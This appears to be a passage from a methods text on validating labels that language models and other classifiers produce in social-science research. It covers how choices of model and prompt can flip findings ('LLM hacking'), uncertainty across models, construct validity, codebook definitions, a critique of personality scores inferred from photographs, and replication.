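Many researchers use a model's labels without correcting them against a human-coded sample. They still have to choose a model, write a prompt and settle details such as how many texts to send at once. Several combinations of these choices usually look reasonable, and they can lead to different findings. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, use the term "LLM hacking" for any such choice that produces a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it. The name comes from p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

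### The same tweets under different settings

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions fixed and varied the task in 12 ways. The model answered the two questions together (in either order) or separately, received tweets one at a time or in groups of six, and did or did not state its confidence. They ran each combination three times.

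Labels from repeated runs of the same model and task version agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91. When the model stayed the same but the task version changed, the median was 0.76. The measured share of hateful tweets ranged from 14.5 to 53.0 percent across the 84 combinations of model and task version. The choice of model mattered most, with an average share of 18.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 39.8 percent for GPT-4o mini.

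Sending tweets in batches of six lowered the measured share of offensive tweets by 5.9 points on average. Pipal and colleagues had found that batching barely affected most models' accuracy, but even a small loss of accuracy can shift a share if most of the new errors go in one direction. Batching also raised the measured share of hate speech for three models and lowered it for four, so researchers cannot apply one adjustment to all models.

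The wording of the prompt matters too. In *What's in a Prompt?* (2025), Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues tested four models on toxicity, sentiment, attitudes to rumours and the framing of news. Asking for a number instead of a category made every model less accurate and less likely to answer in the requested form. Short prompts cost less but lowered accuracy on tasks such as toxicity. Asking a model to explain its label, which many researchers do to check its reasoning, could greatly change how often it used each category.

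### Testing 2,361 hypotheses

To find out how often such choices change a study's conclusion, Baumann and colleagues took 37 coding tasks from 21 published social science studies. The tasks included judging the tone of political advertisements and whether sentences in British party manifestos leaned left or right on the economy. Eighteen models coded the texts with five to seven prompts per task and produced 13 million labels. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as the hypothesis that Conservative manifestos contain a larger share of economically right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

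The team ran each regression once with human labels and once with each set of machine labels, and treated the human result as correct. If the human labels show no significant difference and the model's labels do, the model has produced a false positive. If the human labels show a significant difference, the model can miss it or reverse its direction. The overall risk of a wrong conclusion is

risk = (false-positive rate + missed rate + reversed rate) / 2

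The first rate covers the hypotheses for which the human labels showed no significant difference, and the other two cover the rest. Dividing by two gives both groups equal weight.

| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| **Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters** | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| **Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters** | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
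| **Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters** | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| **Labels assigned at random** | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The strongest models led to a wrong conclusion in nearly a third of cases, and the smallest did little better than random labels. The risk varied by task, from about 5 percent for detecting humour to more than 65 percent for some models on political ideology. Even when GPT-4o's labels gave a significant effect in the right direction, the size of the effect differed from the human estimate by 41 percent on average.

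### What predicts a wrong conclusion

Conclusions were least reliable near the significance threshold. When the human labels gave a p-value just above 0.05, the models' labels produced a false positive up to about 70 percent of the time.

The team also ran a regression to predict which conclusions would be wrong. Whether the original analysis had found a significant difference accounted for 57 percent of what the regression explained, the task for 21 percent, the distance from the threshold for 10 percent, and the model's accuracy for 8 percent. The two prompt features the team included, level of detail and whether the prompt contained examples, together accounted for about 0.1 percent.

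The regression explained only 15 percent of the variation in whether conclusions were wrong, and these percentages are shares of that 15 percent. Those shares also understate the importance of the prompt, because a bad prompt leads to wrong conclusions mainly by making the labels less accurate, and the regression counts accuracy separately. For a typical model, the best and worst prompts for a task differed by more than 10 points on F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

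Highly accurate labels did not guarantee correct conclusions. In one task, which used 489 children's essays, some labels with an F1 of 93 percent still led to wrong conclusions for half the hypotheses. At that F1, roughly 34 essays have the wrong label, enough to change many comparisons in so small a collection.

### Choosing the settings that give the desired result

The figures so far are for a researcher who picks one reasonable combination of model and prompt without looking at the results. Baumann's team also asked what a dishonest researcher could achieve by trying every combination. For 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination gave a false positive. For 98.1 percent of the real differences, at least one combination hid the difference, and for 68.3 percent, at least one reversed it.

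In its summary, the team attributes this to "just a handful of prompt paraphrases", but the researcher in its study could choose among 90 or more combinations of model and prompt for some tasks. The chance of at least one false positive is 19 percent with four independent codings and 99 percent with 90. Codings of the same texts are not independent, but the number of attempts still explains much of the result. Using only the seven strongest models, a researcher could find a false positive for 69.7 percent of hypotheses and hide 68.1 percent of real differences.

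At least one combination of model and prompt also led to the correct conclusion for 99.2 percent of the hypotheses where no difference existed and 96.2 percent of the others. A reader who sees only one combination therefore cannot tell whether it was the first or the last the researcher tried.

### How well human labels protect a study

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies that use a human-coded sample. The remedies differed in how the team chose texts for human coding, which model it used, and whether it analysed the human labels alone, mixed them with machine labels or applied a correction like those in the previous section.

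Analysing 100 human labels alone gave false positives about 10 percent of the time. Mixing human and machine labels without a correction gave them 30 to 38 percent of the time. The paper sums this up as 100 human labels outperforming 100,000 machine labels, although none of its tasks had more than 10,000 texts.

However, a low false-positive rate is easy to achieve with little data, because small samples rarely produce significant results, whether real or false. Suppose 20 percent of posts in one group and 30 percent in another are hostile. A researcher with 50 human labels from each group would find a significant difference only about one time in five. In the study, random labels had a false-positive rate of only 8 percent, but they missed nearly all real differences.

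One correction, confidence-driven inference, brought false positives down to the intended 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels, but the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with combining human and machine labels without correction. With 1,000 human labels and no machine labels, the overall risk of error was about 20 percent, lower on average than with any method that used a model. Testing the models on a human-coded sample and choosing the best one lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

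Surprisingly, human labels alone did better than the corrections. Dallas Card, in *Language Model Hacking*, notes that in theory a correction should usually improve on the human labels, and suspects that a few unusual cases distorted the average. Rare categories may partly explain the result. The team turned each category into a separate yes-or-no task, and one dataset had 48 categories, so a sample of 100 texts would contain about two from a typical category. The correction software sometimes failed because it had too few labelled texts, and the team had to try other settings. In Ludwig and colleagues' tests on congressional bills, however, corrections did beat human labels alone.

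### Is the human answer the right one?

The 31 percent figure depends on treating the human labels as correct. For many of the tasks, only one person had labelled each text. Where several people had, Baumann's team dropped the texts on which the labellers disagreed. Card notes that a strong model may be more reliable than the crowd workers or students who supplied some of the labels, in which case some of the conclusions counted as wrong would be correct.

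Dropping the disputed texts also explains why Baumann's team found no link between how well people agreed on a task and how often the models led to wrong conclusions. Without those texts, only five of the tasks for which the team could calculate human agreement had less than perfect agreement. The result can therefore be true alongside that of Nakamura and colleagues, who found that models also disagreed with one another mostly on texts that divided human coders.

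A second human team might also have reached different conclusions. If one team's labels put an effect exactly at p = 0.05, small disagreements would push a second team's p-value above 0.05 about half the time. The study compares the models with random labels but not with a second set of coders, so the human equivalent of the 31 percent figure is unknown.

In the basketball study, FairFace and the human coders gave similar estimates that fell on opposite sides of the threshold. Baumann and colleagues checked how common this was by testing whether the machine and human estimates differed significantly. The estimates differed significantly in 58 to 66 percent of the cases with wrong conclusions. If the check is right, the strongest models clearly contradicted the human labels for about 20 percent of hypotheses, rather than 31 percent. But the estimates also differed significantly in 21 to 28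 percent of the cases where the conclusions matched.

Card also questions the hypotheses. About half came from information in the original datasets, such as an author's gender. The team generated the rest automatically by splitting texts by length, by whether they contained a common word, or at random. Few researchers would test whether long texts are more hostile than short ones, and a word used to split the texts can also influence the model's labels. The random splits would have made a cleaner test, since any real difference between two random halves is due to chance, but the paper does not report a separate false-positive rate for them.

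### Retests and newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far more capable. In the study, larger models carried less risk of a wrong conclusion, but moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered the risk for Llama by only 5 points. This effect of size is weak evidence about later generations. Newer models would probably produce fewer wrong conclusions than the models in the table, given how closely they matched the human coders in the replication by Nakamura and colleagues.

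GPT-5.4 still showed the same problem as the older models in the experiment by Reiter and colleagues. Its labels were stable between runs but less stable between versions of the task.

Other teams have also found that published estimates depend on the model. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used eight models to score pupils' essays from an experiment in elementary schools, then re-estimated the effect of the teaching programme. How closely a model's scores tracked the human scores did not reliably predict the size or direction of the error in its estimate. Yang (2025) summarises a retest of 14 political science papers with 15 models. The format of the prompt had a small effect, adding a few examples helped only slightly, and the corrections needed at least 600 to 1,000 human labels to be worthwhile. Card objects to this last figure because it appears to come from comparing the corrected estimates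 with uncorrected ones, whose narrow intervals ignore the model's errors. He thinks it would be better to compare them with estimates from the human labels alone.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) also reports that the choice of model can change estimates, and argues that always needing a human sample puts the usefulness of language models in doubt. The second claim seems too strong. In the earlier example of 100,000 texts, combining a model with 500 human labels was as precise as using 970 human labels alone. Whether saving 470 labels justifies the extra work of using a model depends on how hard the texts are to code by hand.

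### Uncertainty that more texts do not reduce

Besides wrong labels, an ordinary confidence interval ignores the difference that another model or prompt would have made. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adds this missing uncertainty. In simplified form, leaving out the ways these sources interact,

variance of the estimate = text variance / number of texts + prompt variance / number of prompts + model variance / number of models

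Suppose a model labels 30 percent of 10,000 posts hostile. The usual standard error is 0.46 percentage points. If estimates from equally suitable models have a standard deviation of 3 points, the full standard error is √(0.46² + 3²), or 3.03 points. Collecting a million posts would lower it only to 3.00. Averaging the labels of three models on the original 10,000 posts would lower it to about 1.8.

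Messing applied the full version to two tasks. In one, models judged whether chatbots' answers were unsafe, which is much like coding posts for hostility. The other was about political ideology. The usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than those from the full version. In another test, models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95 percent interval contained the average result of all the models and prompts only 78 percent of the time. It did better with 100 comparisons.

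In the safety task, differences between the three judging models accounted for 44 percent of the variance, and prompt wording accounted for less than half a percent. Another 12 percent came from prompts affecting some models differently from others. Using three models and three prompts cut the standard error by 49 percent with nine times as many model calls. Using all three models with five prompts and eight repetitions cut it by only 5 percent more, with 120 times as many calls.

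For the share of offensive tweets in the data that Reiter and colleagues used, the usual interval extends only 1.5 points to either side of the estimate. Allowing for the version of the task widens this to 11.1 points, and also allowing for the model widens it to 12.8. The widest interval probably overstates the uncertainty in a careful study, because it treats a small, unstable Llama model as just as good a choice as GPT-5.4. A researcher with a human-coded sample could have ruled out the weakest models first.

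Researchers have proposed several ways to account for this uncertainty in a study. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends using several models, several prompts and repeated runs. Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among models to choose texts for people to review and to calculate a range for the final estimate. Baumann and colleagues favour reporting the results of all reasonable combinations. Card is sceptical because it is hard to say which combinations are reasonable, and running them all may be expensive. Averaging also does not remove any error that the models share, and the interval around the average does not reflect that error.

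### The same freedom with human coders

Researchers who used human coders also made choices that could change their results, such as how to write the codebook, hire and train the coders, and settle disagreements. Reiter and colleagues re-analysed 44,900 human ratings of the same 3,000 tweets, collected with five versions of the rating task, and found that the measured shares varied with a standard deviation of 2.7 to 3.3 points. The standard deviation across the versions given to the models was 5.6 to 5.7 points. The comparison is rough because the two sets of versions differed in other ways, but human coding was clearly sensitive to design.

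The main difference between human coders and models is how much time and money another attempt takes. At the pace of Hartmann's annotators, trying ten codebooks on 3,000 tweets would take one person 300 to 600 hours. At the price that Pipal and colleagues paid for one question per request, trying ten prompts would cost about $100. Human coders would also know that the researcher had made them start again nine times, but a researcher can discard prompts without leaving a record. Baumann and colleagues conclude that large-scale manipulation of human coding is possible in theory but impractical.

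They also argue that LLM hacking differs from p-hacking because it changes the data instead of the analysis. Card replies that the texts are the data and labelling them is part of the analysis, so LLM hacking is ordinary p-hacking with many more options. Card's view seems more useful in practice because it implies that familiar safeguards against p-hacking, such as fixing the settings before seeing the results, also apply to LLM hacking.

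A human-coded sample limits a researcher's choices but does not remove them. She still chooses the coders and the codebook's instructions, and she can drop texts as too ambiguous, as Baumann's team did for good reasons.

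## Testing whether a classifier measures the intended concept

A human-coded sample lets a researcher measure how often a classifier disagrees with the coders, but not whether the coders' labels capture the concept she set out to study. If her codebook counts every swear word as hostility, the coders and the classifier will both label friendly swearing as hostile. Their agreement will be high, and an estimate corrected to match the coders' labels will still count friendly swearing as hostility.

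Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the intended concept. Agreement with human labels is one kind of evidence about it, and many of the other kinds need little extra coding.

### Other kinds of evidence

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same concept. Human labels are the usual comparison, but a researcher who scores parties from their manifestos could also compare her scores with a survey of experts on those parties. Two measures can agree because they have the same error. For example, the two programs for analysing children's speech both understated the difference that siblings make.

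Discriminant validity is the degree to which a measure distinguishes the intended concept from others, especially those that often occur alongside it. Harsh criticism of a policy can resemble hostility without being hostile. In the invented sample of 1,000 posts, the classifier wrongly flagged 40 of the 900 harmless posts. Suppose 60 of the 900 were harsh criticism and the classifier flagged 30 of them. It would then have flagged half of the harsh criticism and about 1 percent of the other harmless posts. A study using these labels to test whether opposition parties are more hostile than governing parties would partly measure which parties criticise more.

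A measure has content validity if it covers everything the concept includes. The same classifier found 80 of the 100 hostile posts. If 80 of those 100 posts were open insults and 20 were veiled threats, it could have found 76 of the insults (95 percent recall) and only 4 of the threats (20 percent recall). Those recall rates could be acceptable in a study of rudeness but not in a study of intimidation.

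A measure should also predict what the concept predicts. In one of the studies that Desai and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's ratings of the sentiment in people's writing predicted their depressive symptoms three weeks later, as one would expect if the ratings captured mood. This evidence is indirect, because a prediction can succeed when the measure picks up something else related to the outcome, or fail because the theory behind it is wrong. The evidence is weakest when both sides of the comparison come from the same source. For example, Bisbee and colleagues checked whether a model's simulated survey answers matched the explanations the model gave for them. The same model wrote both, so a match is weak evidence about real voters.

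Finally, researchers can check face validity by reading some of the labels and judging whether they look plausible. This takes an hour or two and catches gross errors.

### How published studies check their labels

Desai and colleagues also recorded how researchers had validated the 50 measurements in their review, most of which lacked a proper definition of the concept. For 8 of the 50, the researchers reported no validation, and 5 of those 8 were used in the main analysis of a paper. Some researchers validated one measurement but not others in the same paper. Sultan and colleagues had a model code headlines for four concepts but validated only the one most central to their question.

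Researchers reported some validation for the other 42 measurements, but for 28 of these they used only one kind of evidence. That evidence was nearly always agreement with another measure, which they checked for 38 or 39 of the 50 measurements (the paper gives both figures). The next most common check was whether the labels supported a prediction from theory.

The comparisons were often weak. For 6 measurements, the researchers used human labels without reporting how well the coders agreed with one another. Most researchers reported percentage agreement or a correlation, neither of which corrects for chance agreement. In one case the human-coded sample was 50 posts out of 68,000. If 5 percent of the 68,000 posts belonged to the category, the sample would contain about two or three of them.

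For 16 measurements, researchers compared the model with another program. In 8 of these, the program was a ready-made tool such as LIWC, which counts words from fixed lists, and for 6 of the 8 nobody had checked that the tool worked on the material. A language model that disagrees with a word counter may well be the better measure, so neither agreement nor disagreement in these cases is much evidence of how well the model measures the concept.

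Desai and colleagues warn that checking new measures only against old ones can carry old mistakes forward, and they recommend several kinds of evidence for each measurement. Their review covers the first wave of such papers in a handful of leading journals, so practice may differ elsewhere or have changed since late 2025.

### When the codebook leaves something out

A short definition is a problem because many concepts have several reasonable definitions. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) compares the definitions of "protest" in four codebooks used to build datasets of political events.

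| Codebook | Minimum number of people | Labour strikes | Violence by protesters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ACE** | "A large number" | Included | Included |
| **ACLED** | Three | Excluded unless people also demonstrate | Excluded |
| **CAMEO** | None stated | Included | Included, as a separate type of protest |
| **Crowd Counting Consortium** | None | Not coded, for lack of resources | Included |

A sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows describes a protest under three of these codebooks but not under ACLED. None of the four definitions is wrong, but a researcher who asks a language model "Is this a protest?" does not learn which one the answer fits.

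Halterman and Keith used a simulation to test the effects of an incomplete codebook. They imagined a researcher studying whether peaceful protests raise the vote against a government. In their simulated data, peaceful protests raise that vote and violent events lower it. The complete codebook excludes violent events from the definition of a protest. The incomplete one does not mention violence, so anyone who follows it labels violent events as protests too. These made up about a quarter of all events labelled protests.

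In the simulation, an imaginary expert who never misapplied the codebook labelled 1,000 of 10,000 documents, and an imaginary model labelled all 10,000. Halterman and Keith varied the model's error rate from 20 percent to zero, then applied design-based supervised learning, the correction that uses a random human-coded sample. With the complete codebook, the corrected estimates centred on the true effect at every error rate and became more precise as the model improved. With the incomplete codebook, the corrected estimates were too low at every error rate, including zero.

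For example, suppose 100 peaceful protests each raise the opposition vote by 4 points, and 25 riots each lower it by 6. If the codebook counts both as protests, the average effect of a "protest" is (100 × 4 − 25 × 6) / 125, or 2 points, half the effect of a peaceful protest. Neither a better model nor the correction changes this, because the model and the expert follow the same codebook.

The simulation contained no text and no language model, and its expert could not ask whether riots count. A real coder might have asked, and Halterman and Keith give this as one reason to involve people early. An omission causes this kind of bias only if the omitted feature affects the outcome. Leaving out a rule about hunger strikes would do little harm in a study where hunger strikes are rare and affect votes in much the same way as marches.

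A check of content would reveal the problem, though agreement statistics would not. Halterman and Keith suggest listing every aspect that experts consider relevant, such as violence, size and place, and making sure the codebook has a rule for each. They also suggest having two experts code independently, using only the codebook, and checking that they agree almost perfectly. This second test finds ambiguous rules but would miss a clear rule that is wrong for the study.

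However, Halterman and Keith found in earlier work that detailed definitions can sometimes make a model less accurate. Desai and colleagues conclude that a precise definition need not always go into the prompt, as long as the researcher uses it to validate the labels. If a short prompt works better, the researcher can give it to the model, give the coders the full codebook, and correct the model's labels against theirs. Halterman and Keith prefer to give the full codebook to both the model and the coders, but their analysis implies that the short prompt would leave the corrected estimate unbiased, because the coders' labels define the quantity being estimated.

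### Personality scores from photographs

Psychologists have used the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) for decades, so defining them is not the difficulty. Researchers usually measure the traits with a questionnaire that people answer about themselves. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) instead estimated them from a single photograph of each of 96,909 people who had earned an MBA in the United States.

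Economists have found that personality predicts careers about as well as test scores do, but surveys that record both personality and pay are small. Two of the best-known studies covered 828 and 5,025 people. Job applicants can also give the answers employers want. Photographs are available for far more people and, the team argues, harder to manipulate.

The personality scores come from an algorithm described in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (Kachur, Osin and colleagues, 2020). It was trained on the photographs and questionnaires of 12,447 volunteers, and a later version used 128,453 volunteers. Guenzel's team ran the algorithm on LinkedIn profile pictures and called the resulting scores the "Photo Big 5".

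The direct evidence for agreement is weak. In Kachur's validation sample, the photo scores correlated between 0.14 and 0.36 with the volunteers' descriptions of themselves, accounting for 2 to 13 percent of the variation. For two people picked at random, the higher photo score would identify the one who reports more of the trait about 54 percent of the time at a correlation of 0.14 and about 62 percent at 0.36, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Guenzel and colleagues point out that ratings by colleagues and other acquaintances correlate only 0.30 to 0.41 with self-ratings. That is a fair comparison, but an acquaintance's rating draws on years of behaviour and may be right where it differs from the self-rating, whereas there is no similar reason to trust a photo score over a self-rating.

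None of these correlations was measured among the MBA graduates, who are more alike in education and ambition than the volunteers. Correlations usually fall when the people compared differ less. Giving the questionnaire to 500 randomly chosen graduates would have estimated each correlation with a margin of error of about ±0.09, enough to distinguish 0.25 from zero.

The team does show that the scores are fairly stable. It had a second photograph for 273 graduates, from a university directory and taken eight years earlier on average. When it used the directory score to predict the LinkedIn score, the slopes ranged from 0.57 to 0.69. The team also reports slopes of 0.93 to 0.96 when the line has to pass through zero, but these are almost no evidence of stability. The scores cluster around 0.5, so even two unrelated sets of scores would give a slope of about 0.95. Stability is also weak evidence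 that the scores measure personality, since a face's shape and colour are stable too.

### Five traits that overlap

The correlations between the traits are more damaging. The Big Five are meant to be largely separate traits, and psychologists usually expect a measure of one trait to correlate more strongly with another measure of the same trait than with measures of different traits. These are the correlations between some of the photo scores in the MBA sample.

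| Pair of traits | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **Extraversion and openness** | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| **Conscientiousness and extraversion** | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| **Conscientiousness and openness** | 0.64 | −0.31 |
| **Agreeableness and openness** | −0.51 | −0.14 |
| **Agreeableness and conscientiousness** | −0.30 | 0.51 |

Among men, the photo scores for conscientiousness, extraversion and openness are nearly the same. Each correlates with the other two far more strongly than any photo score correlates with the trait it is named after. For two of the pairs, the correlation also has opposite signs in men and women. Kachur's team trained separate networks for men and women, and each network probably used different features of the photographs. That is a likelier explanation than organised men being more curious than average and organised women being less curious.

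Guenzel and colleagues offer some evidence that their photo scores measure something other than cognitive ability. Among graduates of several leading schools, the scores correlated only weakly with grades and admission-test scores, with an average absolute correlation of 0.06 for men and 0.09 for women. But random numbers would also correlate weakly with grades. It matters more whether the scores reflect other things a photograph shows, such as race, class, weight and grooming. The team controlled for several such features, including race, attractiveness, glasses, apparent age and facial expression, most of which it measured with other software. The race labels had correlations of 0.51 to 0.77 with the graduates' own answers, depending on the group, and controlling for a mismeasured variable removes only part of its influence.

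### What the scores predict

The case for the photo scores therefore rests on how well they predict pay. The team regressed pay on the five scores and compared the fifth of graduates with the highest predicted pay to the fifth with the lowest. Among men, the top fifth earned 8.4 percent more than the bottom fifth in their first job, and among women 11.8 percent more. Controlling for race, attractiveness, age, the features of the image and the school attended reduced the gaps to 4.3 and 4.7 percent. For comparison, the pay gap between Black and white graduates was 3.5 percent for men and 7.3 percent for women.

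This way of measuring the gap always produces a positive number, because the regression chooses whichever weights fit best. Given the spread of pay in the data, five sets of random scores would give a gap of about 1 percent for men and 2 percent for women. The main results are clearly larger. In the smaller sample with grades, the team reports a gap of about 16 percent for women, which is not clearly larger than random scores would give. At most 1,100 graduates in that sample had LinkedIn records. If 300 were women, random scores would give a gap of about 18 percent with the same spread of pay, and about 14 percent if pay varied a quarter less. The 22 percent gap for men is harder to explain this way.

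The pay figures are estimates from Revelio Labs, the company that supplied the LinkedIn data. Its model estimates pay from a person's job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, using sources such as visa applications and job advertisements. Two people with the same job at the same firm receive nearly the same figure, even if one negotiated a much higher salary. The study therefore found that photo scores predict which jobs people hold, but it cannot show whether people with certain faces earn more in the same job. The racial gaps in these data have the same limitation.

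Job tenure is better evidence, because it comes from the dates people list rather than from a model. The gap between the top and bottom fifths in time spent at the first employer was 20 percent for men and 37 percent for women. Agreeableness and conscientiousness went with longer stays, as in earlier research using questionnaires. The results for school rank and pay also roughly matched earlier studies, with conscientiousness among the traits linked to better outcomes. Some results don't fit, however, since higher conscientiousness scores went with faster pay growth for men but slower growth for women, and higher openness went with longer stays for men but shorter ones for women.

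Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in the version issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research the following year, add that people tend to enter occupations that value their traits and earn more when their traits and occupation match. This is a more demanding prediction than higher pay in general, since scores that reflected only how prosperous someone looks in a photograph would not obviously produce it. But employers could produce the same pattern by hiring salespeople who look outgoing, whatever their character. The scores would then measure perceived personality, which is a different construct from the one the questionnaire measures.

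The men's jobs could also have affected their photographs. The men were 30 on average when they finished their degrees, but software estimated their average age in the pictures at 34. Many had probably held their first job for years by then, and the job could have led to a professional photographer, a better haircut or a more confident pose. The directory photographs avoid this problem, but the team had them for few people.

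### The charge of revived physiognomy

Physiognomy, the practice of judging character from the face, is ancient. *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* describes how Johann Lavater's essays made it popular in Europe at the end of the eighteenth century. A century later, the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso looked for the physical marks of criminals, and British officials encouraged teachers to pick out "feeble-minded" children by their appearance.

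Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024) argue in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* that machine learning is bringing such ideas back into scientific journals. Kachur's paper is one of their targets. They argue that the inferences have no sound basis and that this leads to harm, because an organisation can present a prejudice about faces as the output of a neutral program. Their article came out before the MBA study, but their objection applies to any study that uses Kachur's algorithm. The technology site Gizmodo made a similar complaint about the MBA study. A writer on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, however, was impressed and called the paper something of a comeback for physiognomy.

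Luck is not a good explanation for the correlations of 0.2 or 0.3 that Kachur's team found, because they tested five traits on more than 12,000 volunteers. One version of the criticism therefore does not apply to their study. A writer at McGill University, summarising Andrews and colleagues, notes that a program tested on 18 personality factors with small sets of photographs will beat chance on a couple of them by luck.

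Guenzel and colleagues give three possible explanations for the correlations between faces and personality. Genes influence both, hormone exposure influences both, and people's responses to a face may shape the character of the person behind it. The team cites estimates that genes account for 30 to 60 percent of the differences in personality. But heredity would let someone infer personality from a face only if some of the same genes affected both, which these estimates do not show. The team leaves the mechanism to other researchers.

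A program could predict questionnaire results and jobs from photographs even if facial structure had no link to character. People who describe themselves as outgoing may choose livelier pictures, and organised people may take more care over theirs. An article on the study in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, also mentions how people present themselves in photographs. If the program picks up such choices, an employer would learn little from it about someone who sat for a standard identity photograph. Comparing self-chosen and standard photographs of the same people, with questionnaires for all of them, would test the physiognomic claim better than more pay data would.

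The 2025 draft does not cite Andrews and colleagues, but it responds to some of their ethical objections. Guenzel's team calls the technique statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form" and says that the study does not advocate using it. The team writes that even if an employer adjusted the scores so that racial groups fared equally, it would still be rejecting individuals for features they can hardly change. However, the draft's abstract describes the measure as "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes". The 2026 abstract drops that phrase and mentions only the concerns about screening.

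This evidence doesn't justify calling the scores a measure of personality. They contain a little information about how people describe themselves and some about the jobs they get. A study that needs a rough predictor of careers could use them, but one estimating how much conscientiousness affects pay would have to assume that the scores are related to pay only through the trait. Under that assumption, if the scores' correlation with the trait is 0.25, the trait must matter about four times as much as the score, so a 4.3 percent pay gap would imply a gap of around 17 percent between people at the two ends of actual personality. A questionnaire study of pay could check this.

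### Checking labels without human coders

Kachur's team could at least compare its results with the volunteers' questionnaires, but sometimes a researcher has no measure she trusts. In *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen (2026) argues that human labellers are a doubtful benchmark because they get tired, change their standards and disagree with one another. For such cases, Hansen proposes testing instead whether a model can use the label to write something like the original text.

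Suppose a model labels a passage from a bank's annual report "negative". The researcher then has the model write 100 new negative passages, giving it only the general topic, style and length. Another program converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates how similar the new passages are to the original. To set a threshold, the researcher repeats the calculation with generated passages in place of the original. The label fails the test if the original scores lower than 95 percent of the generated passages.

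Two preliminary checks guard against a model that is only consistent with itself. When the model labels its own passages, it must give at least 90 percent of them the label it was told to write for. Passages it writes for different labels must also differ from one another. If either check fails, the test provides no evidence about the original label.

Hansen tried this test on five financial texts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025. Labels of positive, neutral or negative passed for all five, although the bank passage passed narrowly, with a similarity of 0.623 against a required 0.620. On a five-point scale, when the model reread passages it had written to be "mostly negative", it gave them that label only 5 to 7 percent of the time. Labels of "clear" or "vague" failed for three of the five texts. The test also detected an error in the model's output, which described the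 bank passage as discussing investments.

Hansen then ran the test on 200 sentences of financial news that people had labelled for sentiment. Where all the labellers had agreed, 82 percent of the model's labels passed and 92 percent matched the human label. Where they had agreed less, 68 percent passed and 65 percent matched. Whenever the model and the people differed, the people had chosen "neutral", and about half of the model's "positive" labels in these cases passed. Hansen takes this as a sign that the model noticed news that could move a share price and the people did not. That may be right for some sentences, but passing the test is poor evidence for it because the same model wrote the comparison texts.

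Hansen considers this circularity and concludes that a wrong label could pass only if the model's errors in reading and writing cancelled out exactly in both directions, as when it reads positive text as negative and also writes positive text when asked for negative. But a wrong label can also pass in a more ordinary way, when the model understands the concept too broadly. Suppose a model treats harsh criticism as hostility. It labels a harsh review "hostile", and when told to write hostile posts it writes harsh reviews. The new posts resemble the original, the model labels them hostile again, and they differ from the mild posts it writes for "not hostile". The label passes every check, but the study measures criticism instead of hostility. This is the same problem as the incomplete definition in Halterman and Keith's simulation, except that here there is no second reader who might notice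 it.

The test can also reject good labels. Four models of different sizes gave the five financial texts identical labels on the three-point scale, yet the smaller models failed more often, mostly on the preliminary checks. Since the labels were the same, the difference came from how well each model could write text as instructed. Models that refuse to write hate speech cannot be tested on that concept, even if they recognise it well.

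The test does detect labels that fit their text badly. In one example, Hansen replaced a single online comment about interest rates with the whole conversation, in which several people joked about when cheap loans would return. The model labelled the conversation negative, and the label failed the test. Readers would also struggle to give that conversation one sentiment, so the sensible response is to split it into separate comments or add a "mixed" category. A researcher with no trusted labels could use the test to find the items and categories that need rethinking, and then read those items herself.

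## Repeating a machine-coded study, and what must be disclosed

Another way to test a finding is to repeat the study, which can mean three things. A rerun uses the same code and data to check that the same numbers come out. A recoding labels the same items with a different instrument, such as new coders or another model, and repeats the analysis. A new-data study tests for the same effect in new material. For the basketball study, a rerun would put the same photographs through FairFace again. A recoding would use people instead, as Colombe and colleagues did, and a new-data study could examine a league in another country.

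Researchers do not agree on names for the different ways of repeating a machine-coded study. Joan Timoneda and Sebastián Vallejo Vera, in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, use "replicability" for a rerun, "robustness" for recoding with another model, and "reproducibility" for applying the same model to new data. Some authorities swap "replicability" and "reproducibility". Researchers who call their results "reproducible" may therefore mean only that their code runs.

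### Errors that studies share

A saved classifier such as FairFace makes a study easy to rerun because anyone can download it and get the same labels. A rerun can expose a bug in the code or a misprinted figure, but it reproduces the classifier's errors exactly.

New data do not remove those errors if the new study uses the same classifier. In the earlier example, a classifier found a false gap between two equally hostile groups. If ten teams each collected 10,000 new posts from each group and ran that classifier, they would all find a gap of about 8 points. Pooling their results would give an interval of 7.6 to 8.4 points, although the true gap is zero. FairFace missed most of the Hispanic officials in Lee and Velez's test, so several studies that counted Hispanic people with it would probably agree on a figure that was far too low.

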